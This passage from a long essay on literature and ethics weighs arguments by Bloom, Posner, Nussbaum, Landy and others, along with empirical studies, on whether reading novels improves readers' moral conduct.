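He discussed the moral question at the Modern Language Association's convention in January 2018, in a session with the literary scholars Joshua Landy and Hogan, Keen's critic. According to an attendee's notes, published by Aqueduct Press as *But Does Fiction Make Us Better?* (2018), Bloom was not entirely convinced that literary scholars are much nicer than scientists or even stockbrokers, and he called the results on fiction and theory of mind fragile. He observed that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *The Birth of a Nation*, the 1915 film that glorified the Ku Klux Klan, are both powerful works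 of empathy. Teachers can choose the right works, he said, but people with more power than literature professors are putting out stories too. He also said that empathy in fiction and journalism always comes through the rhetoric of someone who has already judged who deserves it.

Bloom conceded that once people have decided what is right, they can use empathy to make doing it easier. Defenders of fiction could draw on this concession. A charity worker who has settled on malaria as her cause might read a novel about a family that loses a child to it to keep herself motivated, but the novel would have played no part in her choice of cause.

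These remarks suggest an argument that Bloom leaves partly unstated. A novelist has to choose whose minds readers enter, and readers feel most for those characters. The novelist chooses for the sake of the story and has no reason to choose in proportion to how many people suffer or how badly. A reader who lets these feelings guide her will therefore give some people's interests too much weight and others' too little.

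Bloom imagines a vaccine program that saves many children but closes because one girl falls ill and dies. Suppose a novelist writes a story like that, and over 300 pages readers get to know six-year-old Daniel and his mother, who held his hand during the injection that killed him. Suppose also that the real program causes two deaths a year and prevents 200, and that a reader who has just finished the book has to vote on whether to keep the program.

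If she counts all the deaths equally, she will keep the program. But she may give a death like Daniel's, which she can picture, w times the weight of a death she can't. She would then vote to close the program only if 2w were more than 200, which means weighing Daniel's kind of death more than 100 times as heavily. A novel is unlikely to have that large an effect. If the program prevented only six deaths, any weight above three would be enough. The book is most likely to mislead her when the decision is close, or when she doesn't know the figures, which a novelist has little reason to supply.

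The novel has also given the reader a better idea of what those two deaths a year do to a family, and she might vote for generous compensation as a result. Nussbaum would add that the number 200 means little to someone who has never grasped what a child's death is. That seems right, but the reader should then apply this understanding to all 202 deaths, and the novel focuses it on Daniel. Another novelist could write about a girl who dies of measles in a town without the vaccine. But nobody can write the story of a particular child whom the vaccine saved, because nothing happened to her and even she doesn't know that it saved her.

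It is less clear that reading many novels makes someone lastingly worse at thinking about large numbers of people. Four weeks of reading fiction had no detectable effect on empathy in the trial by Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues, and if novels barely exercise empathy, they can hardly strengthen its biases. Keen's argument also weakens Bloom's. If feeling for characters seldom leads readers to act, as Keen argues, then it seldom leads them to act unfairly. Bloom's worry is more plausible when a single book influences a decision about its own subject, as when someone reads Daniel's story and votes on vaccines the following week.

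### Novels about distant people

One reply to Bloom is that a novelist can point the spotlight at people whom readers would otherwise ignore. Someone who feels little for heroin addicts or refugees may feel a great deal for one of them after 300 pages. Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues argued in 1997 that novels and films can easily induce empathy for members of stigmatized groups, with little burden or risk to the audience. Their experiments used interviews instead of novels. People who felt empathy for one member of such a group, even a convicted murderer, later had better attitudes toward the group as a whole. Bloom's spotlight would lead us to expect the reverse, with the feeling limited to that one person.

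At the 2018 session, Hogan argued similarly that the biases Bloom describes affect the empathy people feel spontaneously, whereas ethicists recommend cultivating empathy and deliberately extending it to everybody. He saw little evidence that literature trains empathy in general, but some evidence that it helps readers see a specific group as human. This distinction is useful because it replaces the broad claim about novels with one that researchers can test book by book.

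Hogan's cultivated empathy takes too long to extend to large numbers of people. At ten minutes each, empathizing with a thousand people would take about 167 hours, and a policy may affect a million. At some point the reader has to let one person stand for many and then count. Some evidence suggests that people can do this with a little help. Moche and colleagues asked some participants how much they would give to one poor child before asking about all twenty. These participants offered an average of $90 for the twenty, compared with $47 from people who heard only the second question. Lake reports that this technique, called unit asking, has held up in replications. So attention to one person needn't crowd out the rest if somebody, such as a novelist or a teacher, then asks about them.

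A field experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck suggests that stories might also work without widening anyone's empathy. Batson mentions it in a discussion published by the National Humanities Center (2009). For a year, some Rwandans listened to a radio soap opera that promoted reconciliation between Tutsi and Hutu. Paluck found that it did little to change listeners' own beliefs but changed their idea of how people around them behaved and should behave, and some of their own behavior. If a story can change what listeners consider normal, it can improve conduct in a way that Bloom's argument doesn't address.

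Bloom's argument also doesn't apply to readers who work out what characters think and feel without sharing those feelings. But such a reader would still understand the reasons of Daniel's mother much better than those of the official who runs the vaccine program, because the novelist chose to show the mother's thoughts. One-sided understanding can mislead a voter too. Landy described works that deliberately limit the audience's empathy, among them Spike Lee's film *Do the Right Thing* and Richard Wright's novel *Native Son*, whose hero is hard to side with. He thinks that such works help people make finer moral judgments and notice how stories manipulate them. If Landy is right, Bloom has given readers a reason to prefer some fiction to other fiction rather than to distrust all of it.

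### Where the bias comes from

Premise 1 could be true because empathy has built-in limits, or because people don't want to feel for outsiders and so don't try. In his book, Bloom says that people can choose where to direct their empathy, and he quotes Barack Obama on choosing to empathize with distant strangers.

*We cannot empathize with what we do not recognize*, a paper on racism in South Africa, reports a result that fits poorly with the idea that empathy has a fixed range. In the study, 85 White participants responded to Black and White people in two scenarios. In the one about structural racism, they reported more concern for the White person (an average of 5.13) than for the Black person (3.15). In the one about an injustice between individuals, they reported far more for the Black person (6.25, against 2.39), and the share who took the Black person's perspective rose from 38% to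 72%. This shows that people don't always feel most for their own group, though it doesn't prove that motivation was responsible, because the scenarios differed in other ways. As the paper's title suggests, people may withhold concern because they haven't seen that anything is wrong, and a novel can help them see it.

Bloom can accept this and keep most of his argument. If our values and our understanding of the facts determine whom we empathize with, then they are the real guide, not empathy. But the reply also implies that a man who doesn't want to feel for immigrants may refuse to feel for one in a novel, or may not read the novel at all.

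### Whether compassion does better

Bloom's alternative is harder to defend if compassion depends on empathy to get started. Hogan thinks a person must feel something like what the other person feels before reaching sympathy. Some doctors have made a weaker claim to Bloom, that they once needed to share patients' feelings but no longer do. Bloom, a developmental psychologist, replies that children between one and three show plenty of kindness and concern, while empathy in his sense develops late and unreliably. Batson also doubts that shared feeling has to come first, since we can feel concern for an unconscious accident victim, who isn't feeling anything.

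Still, empathy doesn't seem to hinder impartial kindness as much as Bloom's argument suggests. Research by the neuroscientist Abigail Marsh and others has found that people who gave a kidney to a stranger respond more strongly than most people to strangers' suffering. These donors show about as little favoritism toward people close to them or like them as anyone does. Perhaps their empathy extends to more people than usual, or perhaps they would have donated without it.

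Batson's work is less helpful to Bloom on fairness. In one experiment, he and his colleagues had women at the University of Kansas read about a volunteer helping Kayla, who had a badly broken leg. The story was the same except that Kayla was a student like themselves, a small child, a dog or a puppy. On a scale from 1 to 7, the women's concern averaged 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Concern evidently doesn't depend on similarity, which supports Bloom's view that it differs from empathy. But it isn't impartial either, if a dog gets more of it than a student with the same injury, and a novelist could exploit this by writing about a child.

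In answer to a question at the 2018 session, Bloom said that compassion has the same pitfalls as empathy, but to a lesser extent. That may be true, since people can at least feel compassion for those they have never pictured, such as future generations. In the 2016 talk, he more convincingly suggested that societies should deal with biases like these through shared norms, because trying hard not to be biased doesn't work very well. The waiting list in Batson's experiment is a rule of that kind. If the hospital keeps to it, the children ahead of Sheri Summers keep their places no matter what the administrator has read.

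## Posner on understanding people and treating them well

Bloom worries about well-meaning people whose feelings mislead them, while Posner asks why reading should make anyone well-meaning at all. Of the three theses in Posner's 1997 essay, only the first, that immersion in literature does not make people better, is about conduct. The other two hold that neither a work's morals nor its author's should affect judgments of its literary value. They bear on conduct because Posner observes that most readers accept the outdated morals in old books as calmly as they accept the outdated weapons. If a reader can enjoy the *Iliad* without warming to slavery or pillage, perhaps she can also enjoy *Hard Times* without becoming kinder. The comparison is suggestive at best, because her firm objections to pillage may keep the *Iliad* from influencing her, and she has no such objections to kindness.

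Posner accepts that some works might improve their readers through the information they convey or the emotional state they induce, but he thinks a critic who picked out those works would have an unrepresentative sample of literature.

### Cultured wrongdoers

Posner says that in Oscar Wilde's day, almost every right-thinking person believed that immersion in the great works of Western civilization made people better. He thinks German history helped discredit this belief. People often described Germany as the world's most cultured nation, yet cultured Germans served both the Kaiser and Hitler willingly and often enthusiastically. Thomas Mann, whom Posner considers Germany's greatest novelist, was an outspoken supporter of Imperial Germany during the First World War. Posner also quotes the critic Geoffrey Hartman, who saw "no hard evidence" that higher education or culture makes people more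 altruistic, and adds in a footnote that there is no soft evidence either.

Posner also quotes the critic K. K. Ruthven's remark that professors of literature do not appear to lead better lives than other people, despite knowing the classics, and are often virulent about one another's shortcomings. Another of his examples is Oliver Wendell Holmes, who was probably the best-read judge in the history of the Supreme Court but wrote the opinion in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) that upheld compulsory sterilization on the ground that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Posner cites a letter as evidence that Holmes had read Jane Austen, so the opinion cannot be explained simply by his having read the wrong books.

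These cases show that reading great literature is not enough to make someone good. They are a problem for anyone who expects a very large effect, such as the legal scholar Richard Weisberg, who on Posner's account interprets novels as bulwarks against another Holocaust. But we can't infer from them whether reading improves people on average. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 60% of Germans who never opened a serious book supported Hitler's regime, compared with 50% of a million otherwise similar people who read a great deal. Reading would then have kept 100,000 people from supporting the regime, and historians could still find half a million well-read supporters.

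To detect such an effect, a historian would have to compare readers and non-readers of the same class, religion and region. Posner compares only countries, observing that the United States was philistine next to Germany. The two countries differed in far too many other ways for this comparison to show the effect of reading.

The individual cases are no more decisive. Posner cites Mann's support for the Kaiser, but a defender of novels could just as fairly cite Mann's later broadcasts against Hitler from exile. Holmes was one of eight justices, out of nine, who voted to uphold the sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell*. If he was the best-read justice in history, the other seven had read less and still voted as he did. Ruthven's remark is an impression of his colleagues, not a count. Posner would do better to cite Wimmer and colleagues' finding that how much fiction people had read over their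 lives had no clear relationship with their moral cognition.

Posner also suggests that immersion in art and literature can cause resentment and feelings of superiority. Perhaps it can, but this is a causal claim too, and he offers no more evidence for it than his opponents offer for theirs.

### Understanding without goodwill

Posner grants that novels help readers understand unfamiliar people, but not that this understanding makes readers more just, because people can use what they know for any purpose. A reader who has spent time with trusting, generous characters and the charming scoundrels who deceive them may become a better manipulator. Posner accuses Nussbaum of repeating Socrates' claim that people do wrong only because they don't know what is right. The comparison with Socrates isn't exact, since someone can know his neighbor well and not know what he owes her, but Posner's point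 doesn't depend on the comparison.

Posner thinks sharing a character's feelings doesn't help either, because "empathy is amoral". A reader may enter the mind of Macbeth, a torturer, or even Hitler, who appears in Richard Hughes's novel *The Fox in the Attic*. Bloom complains that empathy is biased, but on Posner's account even someone who could empathize with everyone equally would have no particular reason to be kind to them.

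Landy (2010), in *Corruption by Literature*, finds an example in *The Golden Bowl*, the novel Nussbaum admires most for its moral attention. Its character Fanny Assingham takes a sustained and detailed interest in her friends' moral entanglements, but Landy considers her a world-class gossip. Her interest needn't involve any concern for them. Other people want intimate knowledge for worse reasons, and Landy gives siblings as an example.

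So understanding people is not enough for good conduct, but it might still do good on average. Suppose a novel makes 100 readers slightly better at seeing what other people want, and 90 of them mean well. If each of the 90 does an amount b of extra good, and each of the other ten does an amount h of extra harm, the novel does more good than harm if h is less than nine times b. It's possible that h is larger than that, since a swindler can do much more harm than a considerate neighbor does good. But Posner would need to argue that it is, and the existence of demagogues who understand people doesn't show that the total harm outweighs the good. Experiments suggest that fiction's effect on mentalizing is small, so b and h are probably both small too.

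Entering Macbeth's mind also doesn't mean coming to approve of him. Booth described fiction as a way to try out other lives at almost no risk, and to try more of them in a month than a reader could test in a lifetime. Someone watching *Macbeth* feels the pull of the crown, and then the dread and emptiness that follow the murder, without killing anyone. However, Currie's objection to Henry James applies here too. Shakespeare decided that murder would make Macbeth miserable, but some real usurpers may have been untroubled.

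Landy's discussion of *Lolita* suggests that readers also need some judgment of their own. A reader who finished Nabokov's novel thinking that abduction and sexual abuse are not so terrible would have read it badly, because its power depends on readers repeatedly stepping back from their empathy with the narrator. But Landy calls a healthy moral compass "the price of admission", because almost everyone who can step back in this way condemned child abuse before opening the book.

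### Talking about right and wrong

Posner rejects the idea that novels help indirectly by giving people moral dilemmas to discuss. He writes that there is no evidence that talking about ethical issues improves ethical performance, and that moral philosophers, their students, literary critics and English majors are no more moral than their peers. He cites no studies of this, but later studies by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust support his claim about moral philosophers.

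For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. They could also check behavior directly on some of these. The ethicists had somewhat stricter moral views. But when Schwitzgebel (2011) announced an earlier version of the paper, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, he reported that they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue. For example, 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors, yet the three groups did not differ significantly in whether they had eaten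 meat at their previous evening meal.

Schwitzgebel and Rust review their research in *The Behavior of Ethicists* and conclude that ethicists on average behave indistinguishably from comparable professors. This is much better evidence than Ruthven's impression because it has comparison groups, but it can't show how studying ethics affects people. Perhaps some philosophers take up ethics because they find it hard to be good, and would behave worse without it. The samples were also too small to reveal modest differences. If about half of each group does something, comparing 200 people with 200 others gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 14 percentage points.

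Experiments on students avoid the first problem, but for a long time there were hardly any. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two usable studies of donations to student charities. They suggested no overall effect, but he thought the research was too limited to support a conclusion.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) then reported a far bigger test in a paper also titled *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*. It involved 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Some students read a ten-page article by James Rachels arguing that eating meat is wrong, and discussed it for 50 minutes. Others did the same with an article on giving to charity. Each group could also watch a short video on its topic. Peter Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism,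 and Bradford Cokelet predicted that the students given the meat article would buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

Schwitzgebel was wrong. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among those who had studied the ethics of meat, the proportion of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell by about a seventh, from 52% to 45%, while in the charity group it stayed at 52%. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied the ethics of meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also tried to measure food choices with vouchers, but learned nothing because few students used them. In *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, Daily Nous quotes the researchers as seeing no evidence that meat-eating went back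 up during the two months they monitored.

A seven-point change from one class is remarkable, and the comparison of ethicists with other professors would usually have missed a difference that small. But the experiment has weaknesses. The researchers could not assign students to groups fully at random, and they could not register their analysis of the receipts in advance because they didn't know what the data would look like. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and everyone who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian, as some told their students. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups, and that another nudge might reverse the effect.

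It is also unclear how much the students' reasoning had to do with it. Schwitzgebel suspects that social influence mattered most, because students may have seen from classmates or teaching assistants that vegetarianism was achievable. He thinks the video may have come second and rational argument last, though his co-authors give reason more credit. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer investigated further in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. They had 730 students read and discuss Rachels's article, showed half of them a video with footage of factory farms, and found that the students ate less meat afterward. They also cite a 2020 study by Jalil and colleagues, in which students likewise bought less meat after learning about the ethics of eating it.

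Posner's statement that there is no evidence is therefore out of date, provided that buying less factory-farmed meat counts as an improvement. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think it does, and partly because students face the choice at almost every meal and their receipts record what they chose. "Be kinder" is closer to what people hope to learn from Dickens, but it is much harder to act on consistently or to measure.

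The result doesn't help the case for novels much, because the students read a philosopher's argument, and a teacher could get the same effect without fiction. Discussing a novel might work as well or better, but nobody has compared the two.

### Becoming what one already is

Posner thinks that literature does change readers. Borrowing an idea from Nietzsche, he says that it helps us become what we are. Donne's love poems won't convince a reader that love is the most important thing in the world unless she already senses it, but they may make her realize that she thinks so. Another reader might discover something less attractive about himself, for example that he revels in the stanza of Yeats's "Under Ben Bulben" that glorifies war. Posner warns that the real self a reader discovers may not be a tame modern liberal.

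Posner calls these effects psychological rather than moral, but they would surely affect conduct. A woman who realizes that love matters most to her may turn down a job abroad, and a man who discovers that he loves the idea of war may enlist. If Posner is right, reading pushes people in different directions, and an experiment that reports only average generosity could miss this. Researchers could check whether donations become more varied after people read a novel, with the generous giving more and the stingy giving less. Posner supports the idea only with examples, so it is no better established than the claim he attacks.

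Landy reaches a similar view using Chaucer's *Nun's Priest's Tale*. A rooster dreams of a fox, his wife tells him to ignore the dream, and a fox then catches him by flattering him into singing with his eyes closed. Most readers take the moral to be that vanity is dangerous. Landy points out that the story equally supports the moral that dreams foretell the future. Readers accept the first moral and reject the second because they already believed that vanity is dangerous and that dreams are not prophetic, so the story has not convinced them of anything.

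Posner concludes that fiction alone can neither corrupt nor morally improve a reasonably sensible reader. A kind reader will resist the Marquis de Sade as strongly as a cruel one will resist Dickens. People may happily adopt gangsters' values while watching a mafia film, but they return to their own afterwards.

This claim is too strong for beliefs in general. Readers of *The Kidnapping* accepted false statements that they had no previous reason to believe, and still accepted them two weeks later. Landy's argument is more plausible for moral convictions, which people hold more firmly than opinions about everyday matters such as toothbrushes. Even so, the Rwandan radio drama that Paluck studied changed some listeners' behavior but had little effect on their own beliefs, so a story may affect what people do without changing their convictions.

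Landy values fiction for clarifying what readers think and for training their mental capacities. On this account a novel won't make anyone want to treat people well, but it may help someone who already wants to, and it would be equally useful to someone who wants to do harm. Posner is less hopeful about fiction's practical uses. He thinks that old people who insist on controlling their own property are easy targets for con men and dishonest advisers, and would usually do better to depend on their families, even though *King Lear* may seem to teach that parents shouldn't put themselves in their children's power.

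Landy thinks fiction can corrupt people who believe it improves them. Someone who looks to stories for moral instruction could become a pacifist after reading one book of Homer and an admirer of violence after reading another. Such a reader might also think that reading is all virtue requires. Landy quotes Rousseau's description of a man who has wept over imaginary sufferings and feels that he owes virtue nothing more. This is the moral self-licensing that Currie suggested, but the evidence for it is weak.

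### Nussbaum and Booth reply

Nussbaum and Posner were colleagues at the University of Chicago, and she had dedicated *Poetic Justice* to him. Her reply to his essay, "Exactly and Responsibly" (1998), appeared in the same journal, as did Booth's. Nussbaum accepts that empathy needs an early education in concern for others. It doesn't follow that upbringing alone leads people to treat others well, though Posner could argue that it does. Good intentions without understanding can be useless, as when someone tries to cheer up a grieving friend who wants to be left alone.

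She makes a larger concession about the cultured Nazis and the English professors. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she explains that she and Booth are talking about what happens between the novel and the mind "during the time of reading". They don't claim that this part of a person's life will dominate the rest, or that it is more likely to do so if the person spends more time reading.

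This answers the objection about professors. If reading more doesn't make a novel's influence more likely to prevail, we have no reason to expect people who read for a living to be better than anyone else. But the same assumption also undermines two common defenses of fiction. One is that reading is practice, since more practice usually helps more. The other is that experiments fail to find large effects because these build up over a lifetime of reading. A teacher who accepts Nussbaum's reply can still hope that *Hard Times* will do her students some good, but she can't promise that reading many novels would do them more.

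Booth had made a bolder claim in *The Company We Keep*, where he wrote that almost everyone except a few theorists would agree that people read for instruction and that "the instruction often works". Such agreement is weak evidence, because we would expect it both if Booth were right and if Currie were right that readers who have learned little sincerely report having learned a lot.

Nussbaum also accuses Posner of agreeing with her without noticing. When he says that Donne can help a reader understand herself, he gives literature a moral role in Nussbaum's sense, which covers any question about how one should live. "That, of course, is what I have been saying all along," she writes. The encyclopedia's entry supports her, and she is right that his remarks don't fit well with a purely aesthetic view of literature. But they still disagree about conduct. Nussbaum expects an ethically good novel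 to have a good influence, other things equal, while Posner expects readers to become more like themselves, for better or worse.

Posner responded in "Against Ethical Criticism: Part Two" (1998). As Dong and Yang summarize it in *The Debate between Posner and Nussbaum*, he repeats that works of art are good or bad but not moral or immoral, and argues that writers may be moral pluralists rather than defenders of conventional morality. He adds that a great work must be open to different interpretations to become a classic, and that critics do no good by pressing their morals on a public whose members hold different values.

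Most of this is about how critics should behave, but the point about openness also applies to readers. In his first essay, Posner listed some of the moral responses *The Golden Bowl* allows. A reader can side with the wronged wife, Maggie, or find her insufferable and side with the adulterers, or dislike all of them for living off inherited money. If thirty students can reasonably reach such different views, we have little reason to expect the novel to improve them all in the same way. Nussbaum could answer that *Hard Times* makes it much clearer whose side to take, but that answer relies on her choice of novel, and Posner objects to how she chose it.

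## Posner on choosing the books that edify

Nussbaum's examples in *Poetic Justice* are *Hard Times*, E. M. Forster's *Maurice*, about a young Englishman who comes to accept that he is gay, and Richard Wright's *Native Son*, about a young black man in Chicago who kills two women. Posner thinks the choice itself is evidence against her. All three novels agree with views she already held, so in his opinion they serve "to illustrate, rather than to shape, her moral stance". Set out as premises, the argument is:

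1. The classics are full of slavery, conquest, bigotry and cruelty, and their authors often seem to approve.
2. So the books that might improve readers are a small part of literature, and someone has to pick them out.
3. Critics pick them by the moral views they already hold.
4. So those views do the moral work, and literature does not.

This is part of Posner's case that immersion in literature doesn't make people better. It needs separate treatment because critics might choose books this way even if some of those books did improve readers.

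### What the classics contain

Posner lists many moral atrocities in the classics, including rape, human sacrifice and slavery in the *Iliad*, anti-Semitism in Shakespeare and Dickens, praise for fascism and communism, and contempt for the poor, the deformed and democratic government. Some items, such as alcoholism, show only what authors wrote about, since describing a drunkard isn't the same as recommending drink. But many others show real approval. Even the edifying books are mixed. Posner notes that *Hard Times* expresses Dickens's fierce dislike of labor unions, so a teacher who wants her students to side with the mill workers has to choose among its chapters as well as among books.

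Nussbaum made clear in her 1998 reply to Posner that she claims benefits only for novels she has selected. Selection is not a flaw in itself. Pharmacists also stock only preselected drugs, and nobody concludes from this that the drugs don't work. But researchers select drugs by their effects on patients, while Nussbaum selected novels by reading them and judging that they would do people good. Her claim therefore depends largely on whether critics can choose novels by anything other than their agreement with them.

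### Three novels and their rivals

Posner thinks *Hard Times* is a fine novel but a shallow tract against economics. Its target, Gradgrind, treats his own family like strangers in a market, a mistake no economist today makes. He considers *Maurice* the weakest of Forster's novels and finds its ideas about homosexuality dated. He says *Native Son* is accurate about race relations in the 1930s but not the 1990s, and that we already know by heart its lesson that hatred and shame deform people. But he also says Nussbaum has fairly good grounds for believing that many white people lack any feeling for the problems, or even the humanity, of the poorest black men and boys. If she is right, many people have not yet learned that lesson.

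He then asks why she used *Native Son* rather than *Othello*, a far better work. If literature improved people just by being literature, she could have picked the three greatest works without checking whether their themes were liberal. But *Othello* would be a risky choice. Its hero believes lies about his wife and smothers her, other characters compare him to an animal, and Shakespeare may have meant the audience to find the marriage unnatural, though Posner admits he is guessing. One safer reading is that a man married to a much younger woman is prone to jealousy, but then the play teaches little about race.

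The example counts against the view that great books improve people because they are great. It counts less against Nussbaum, who can hold that a weaker novel sometimes does more good. Posner himself should expect this, since he thinks a work's morals have nothing to do with its literary quality. In Koopman's experiment, too, readers of life stories by little-known authors gave to the depression charity more often than readers of prize-winning authors.

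Posner is more persuasive when he lists the novels that Nussbaum left out. He argues that a critic who really looked to literature for ethical insight would compare books that disagree. She would set *Hard Times* beside William Dean Howells's *The Rise of Silas Lapham*, whose businessman goes bankrupt rather than cheat a buyer, and *Maurice* beside Thomas Mann's "Death in Venice". She would set *Native Son* beside *Prester John*, John Buchan's adventure story about a young Scot who helps defeat an African uprising. Hanel and Jansen make a related complaint, that Nussbaum chose *Hard Times* to make a point in ethics.

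Suppose a student reads both Wright and Buchan and decides that Wright is closer to the truth about black people. She can't confirm this from the two novels alone, so she has to rely on history, on people she knows, or on a prior belief in human equality. Even Posner's reading list, then, wouldn't make novels an independent source of values. But she would learn from it that a good storyteller can make either side attractive, which she might not learn from books chosen because they agree with each other.

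### *The Golden Bowl*

After choosing a book, the critic still has to decide what it teaches. In *The Golden Bowl*, the rich American Maggie Verver marries a penniless Italian prince, and her widowed father marries her friend Charlotte. The prince and Charlotte, who are in love, have an affair. Maggie finds out, wins her husband back with great tact, and gets Charlotte sent away.

Nussbaum (2003), in *Literature and Ethical Theory*, returns to a late scene in which Maggie watches the others suffer and then, as her husband comes toward her, hides her face to avoid seeing too much. Nussbaum thinks love sometimes requires looking away, and that readers who follow Maggie's efforts to see clearly and be merciful are practicing both.

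Besides readings that side with Maggie or with the adulterers, Posner describes one in which the prince is a gold digger and Maggie is poor-spirited for forgiving him. In another, James warns women against making marriage their whole career. In a third, the book is a grim parody of nineteenth-century marriage and the capitalism behind it. Posner doubts that James was a moralist at all and thinks he was "something a good deal stranger". He also points out that Nussbaum herself, in a 1995 essay, criticized Maggie and her father for treating their spouses as fine antique furniture and so denying them human status.

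Nussbaum may have arrived at that criticism by rereading the novel and seeing something she had missed, in which case James had more to teach her. But the essay was about treating people as objects, so she may, as Posner would expect, have brought the idea to the novel rather than found it there.

Nussbaum can reply that *The Golden Bowl* is valuable as practice in paying attention, not as a set of instructions. But people improve at a skill mainly when they can tell they have made a mistake. An archer who can't see where her arrows land won't get much better. If the text supports seeing Maggie as either merciful or cruel, a reader who chooses the wrong view won't find out. Other readers can help a little. A classmate might point out that she has overlooked Charlotte's misery, which would correct her attention even if they never agreed about Maggie.

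### What a chosen book can still do

Landy (2008), in *A Nation of Madame Bovarys*, imagines someone giving Voltaire's *Candide* to a friend who believes that God works in the world. The friend makes him read C. S. Lewis in return, and neither changes their mind. Landy concludes that "morally improving" is "merely a compliment we pay to works whose values agree with ours". If so, the chosen books are useless for improving conduct. But critics can choose books by their own values without this being true, because a book could still help readers act on values they already hold, just as an alarm wakes someone who already wants to get up at six.

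A chosen book might help a reader apply a value she already holds. Currie and colleagues quote Noël Carroll's view that art generally teaches people how to apply maxims to concrete cases, not new maxims. A judge who believes in equal treatment may never have asked what a law against sodomy does to a man like Maurice. Reading Forster's novel might help her notice that her principle already covers his case. West doubts that novels train sympathy in general, but finds this sort of effect much more believable. She thinks novels may teach readers about people they would otherwise know little about, and that this may lead them to care.

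A book is less likely to correct a reader's values if she chose it herself, because she has already put aside the books that disagree with her most. Nussbaum answers that readers start with rough principles, judge the book by them, and then use the book to test those principles.

*Native Son* shows how this could happen. Nussbaum expects readers to feel inclined to mercy toward its hero, Bigger Thomas, because other people created the circumstances that formed him. The critic David Bromwich, reviewing *Poetic Justice* in the London Review of Books, points to passages she does not account for. Wright says that after the murders Bigger "had created a new life for himself", and that he was living truly and deeply. Bigger's lawyer pleads that he is a victim, but Bromwich thinks Wright keeps Bigger's own view of himself separate from that plea. A liberal reader who noticed this might realize that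 she had pitied Bigger without considering what he thinks. So a book can contain more than the critic chose it for. But if Bromwich is right, Nussbaum missed it, and most readers are less careful than she is.

A chosen book can also strengthen bad values. A segregationist teacher could choose novels the way Nussbaum does and praise them in the same terms. Nussbaum sees this danger, and by 2003 she was writing that racism and sexism infect readers' loves, and that for every person who embraces the mentally handicapped because of Faulkner or Dickens, dozens will have crude stereotypes reinforced by other fiction. She has no figures for this, but the estimate is striking from a defender of novels. Her remedy is ethical theory, which gives readers principles to choose by. Feijóo (2023) reports in *Una defensa débil del proyecto filosófico-literario de Martha Nussbaum* that she had said something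 similar in her reply to Posner, where she wrote that the selected works need a close connection to the arguments of ethical theory. That concedes a good deal to Posner, since at least some of the principles then come from outside the novels, though it remains in dispute whether the novels add anything.

### Whether the novel's form favors concern for people

In her defense, Nussbaum also argues that the form of the novel "invites concern and respect for any story to which it directs the reader's attention", so a novelist who treats some people as inferior is working against the form. If this is right, Nussbaum's choice of books matters less.

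Posner replies by sorting the great novelists into groups. Austen, James, Wharton, Proust and Fitzgerald write about people who live off the labor of others, and their novels barely mention the workers. Dumas, Scott, Dostoevsky and Waugh disparage liberty and equality. Many others are preoccupied with adultery, manliness or metaphysics. He thinks most of the best novels probably fall into groups like these. The sorting is hasty, and he admits exceptions such as Wharton's *The House of Mirth*. But if even half of the best novelists worked against the novel's form, the form can't constrain novelists much.

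Bromwich more usefully distinguishes dignity from equality. Outside satire, novelists treat their characters as worth sustained attention, but they needn't treat them as equals. Austen values Elizabeth Bennet's moral intelligence well above her father's and further still above her mother's, and rewards her with a marriage that makes the difference real. So the novel may well encourage concern for the characters who get attention, but the novelist chooses who they are. Nussbaum later came close to accepting this, acknowledging that novels are uneven in their attention, that readers are usually drawn to characters like themselves, and that the novel may not be ideally suited to fostering equal regard for everyone.

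### Novels that changed public life

Novels can still have effects, and Posner grants that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* helped the abolitionists. It sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year. The historian David Potter thought that nobody could measure its influence precisely, but that Northern attitudes to slavery were never quite the same afterward. The story that Lincoln greeted Stowe as the little woman who had made the great war is much weaker evidence, because Daniel Vollaro, who traced it, found no record of the remark from Lincoln's lifetime.

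Half a century later, a stage version of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* so angered the Southern writer Thomas Dixon that he began writing novels in reply. *The Clansman* (1905) presents the Ku Klux Klan as heroes who rescue white Southerners from black violence, and D. W. Griffith based *The Birth of a Nation* on it. The men who revived the Klan in 1915, the year of the film, copied cross burning from Dixon's fictional Klansmen, since the original Klan had not done it. Historians generally think that the film helped the new Klan recruit. The economist Desmond Ang (2023) followed the film's five-year tour and found that lynchings and race riots rose sharply when it arrived in a county, and that it increased local support for the Klan in the 1920s. His evidence is about the film rather than the novel, but it is better evidence of cause than anyone has for Stowe, because the film reached different places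 at different times.

Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* had a good effect, but not the one he wanted. He hoped readers would pity the immigrants who worked in Chicago's meatpacking plants and turn to socialism. Instead they worried about their meat, and he complained that he had aimed at the public's heart and hit its stomach. Within months, federal investigators had confirmed much of what he described, and Congress had passed laws on meat inspection and food purity. The novel was only one cause of these laws. Reformers had campaigned for a food law for years, and the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the big packers favored federal inspection.

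Sinclair's experience also bears on Posner's conclusion that a book's moral effect comes entirely from the values of the person who chose it. If that were true, a socialist who recommended *The Jungle* should have produced more socialists. The main result was safer meat, so the book contributed something that neither he nor Sinclair had put first.

### Why fiction may increase bias

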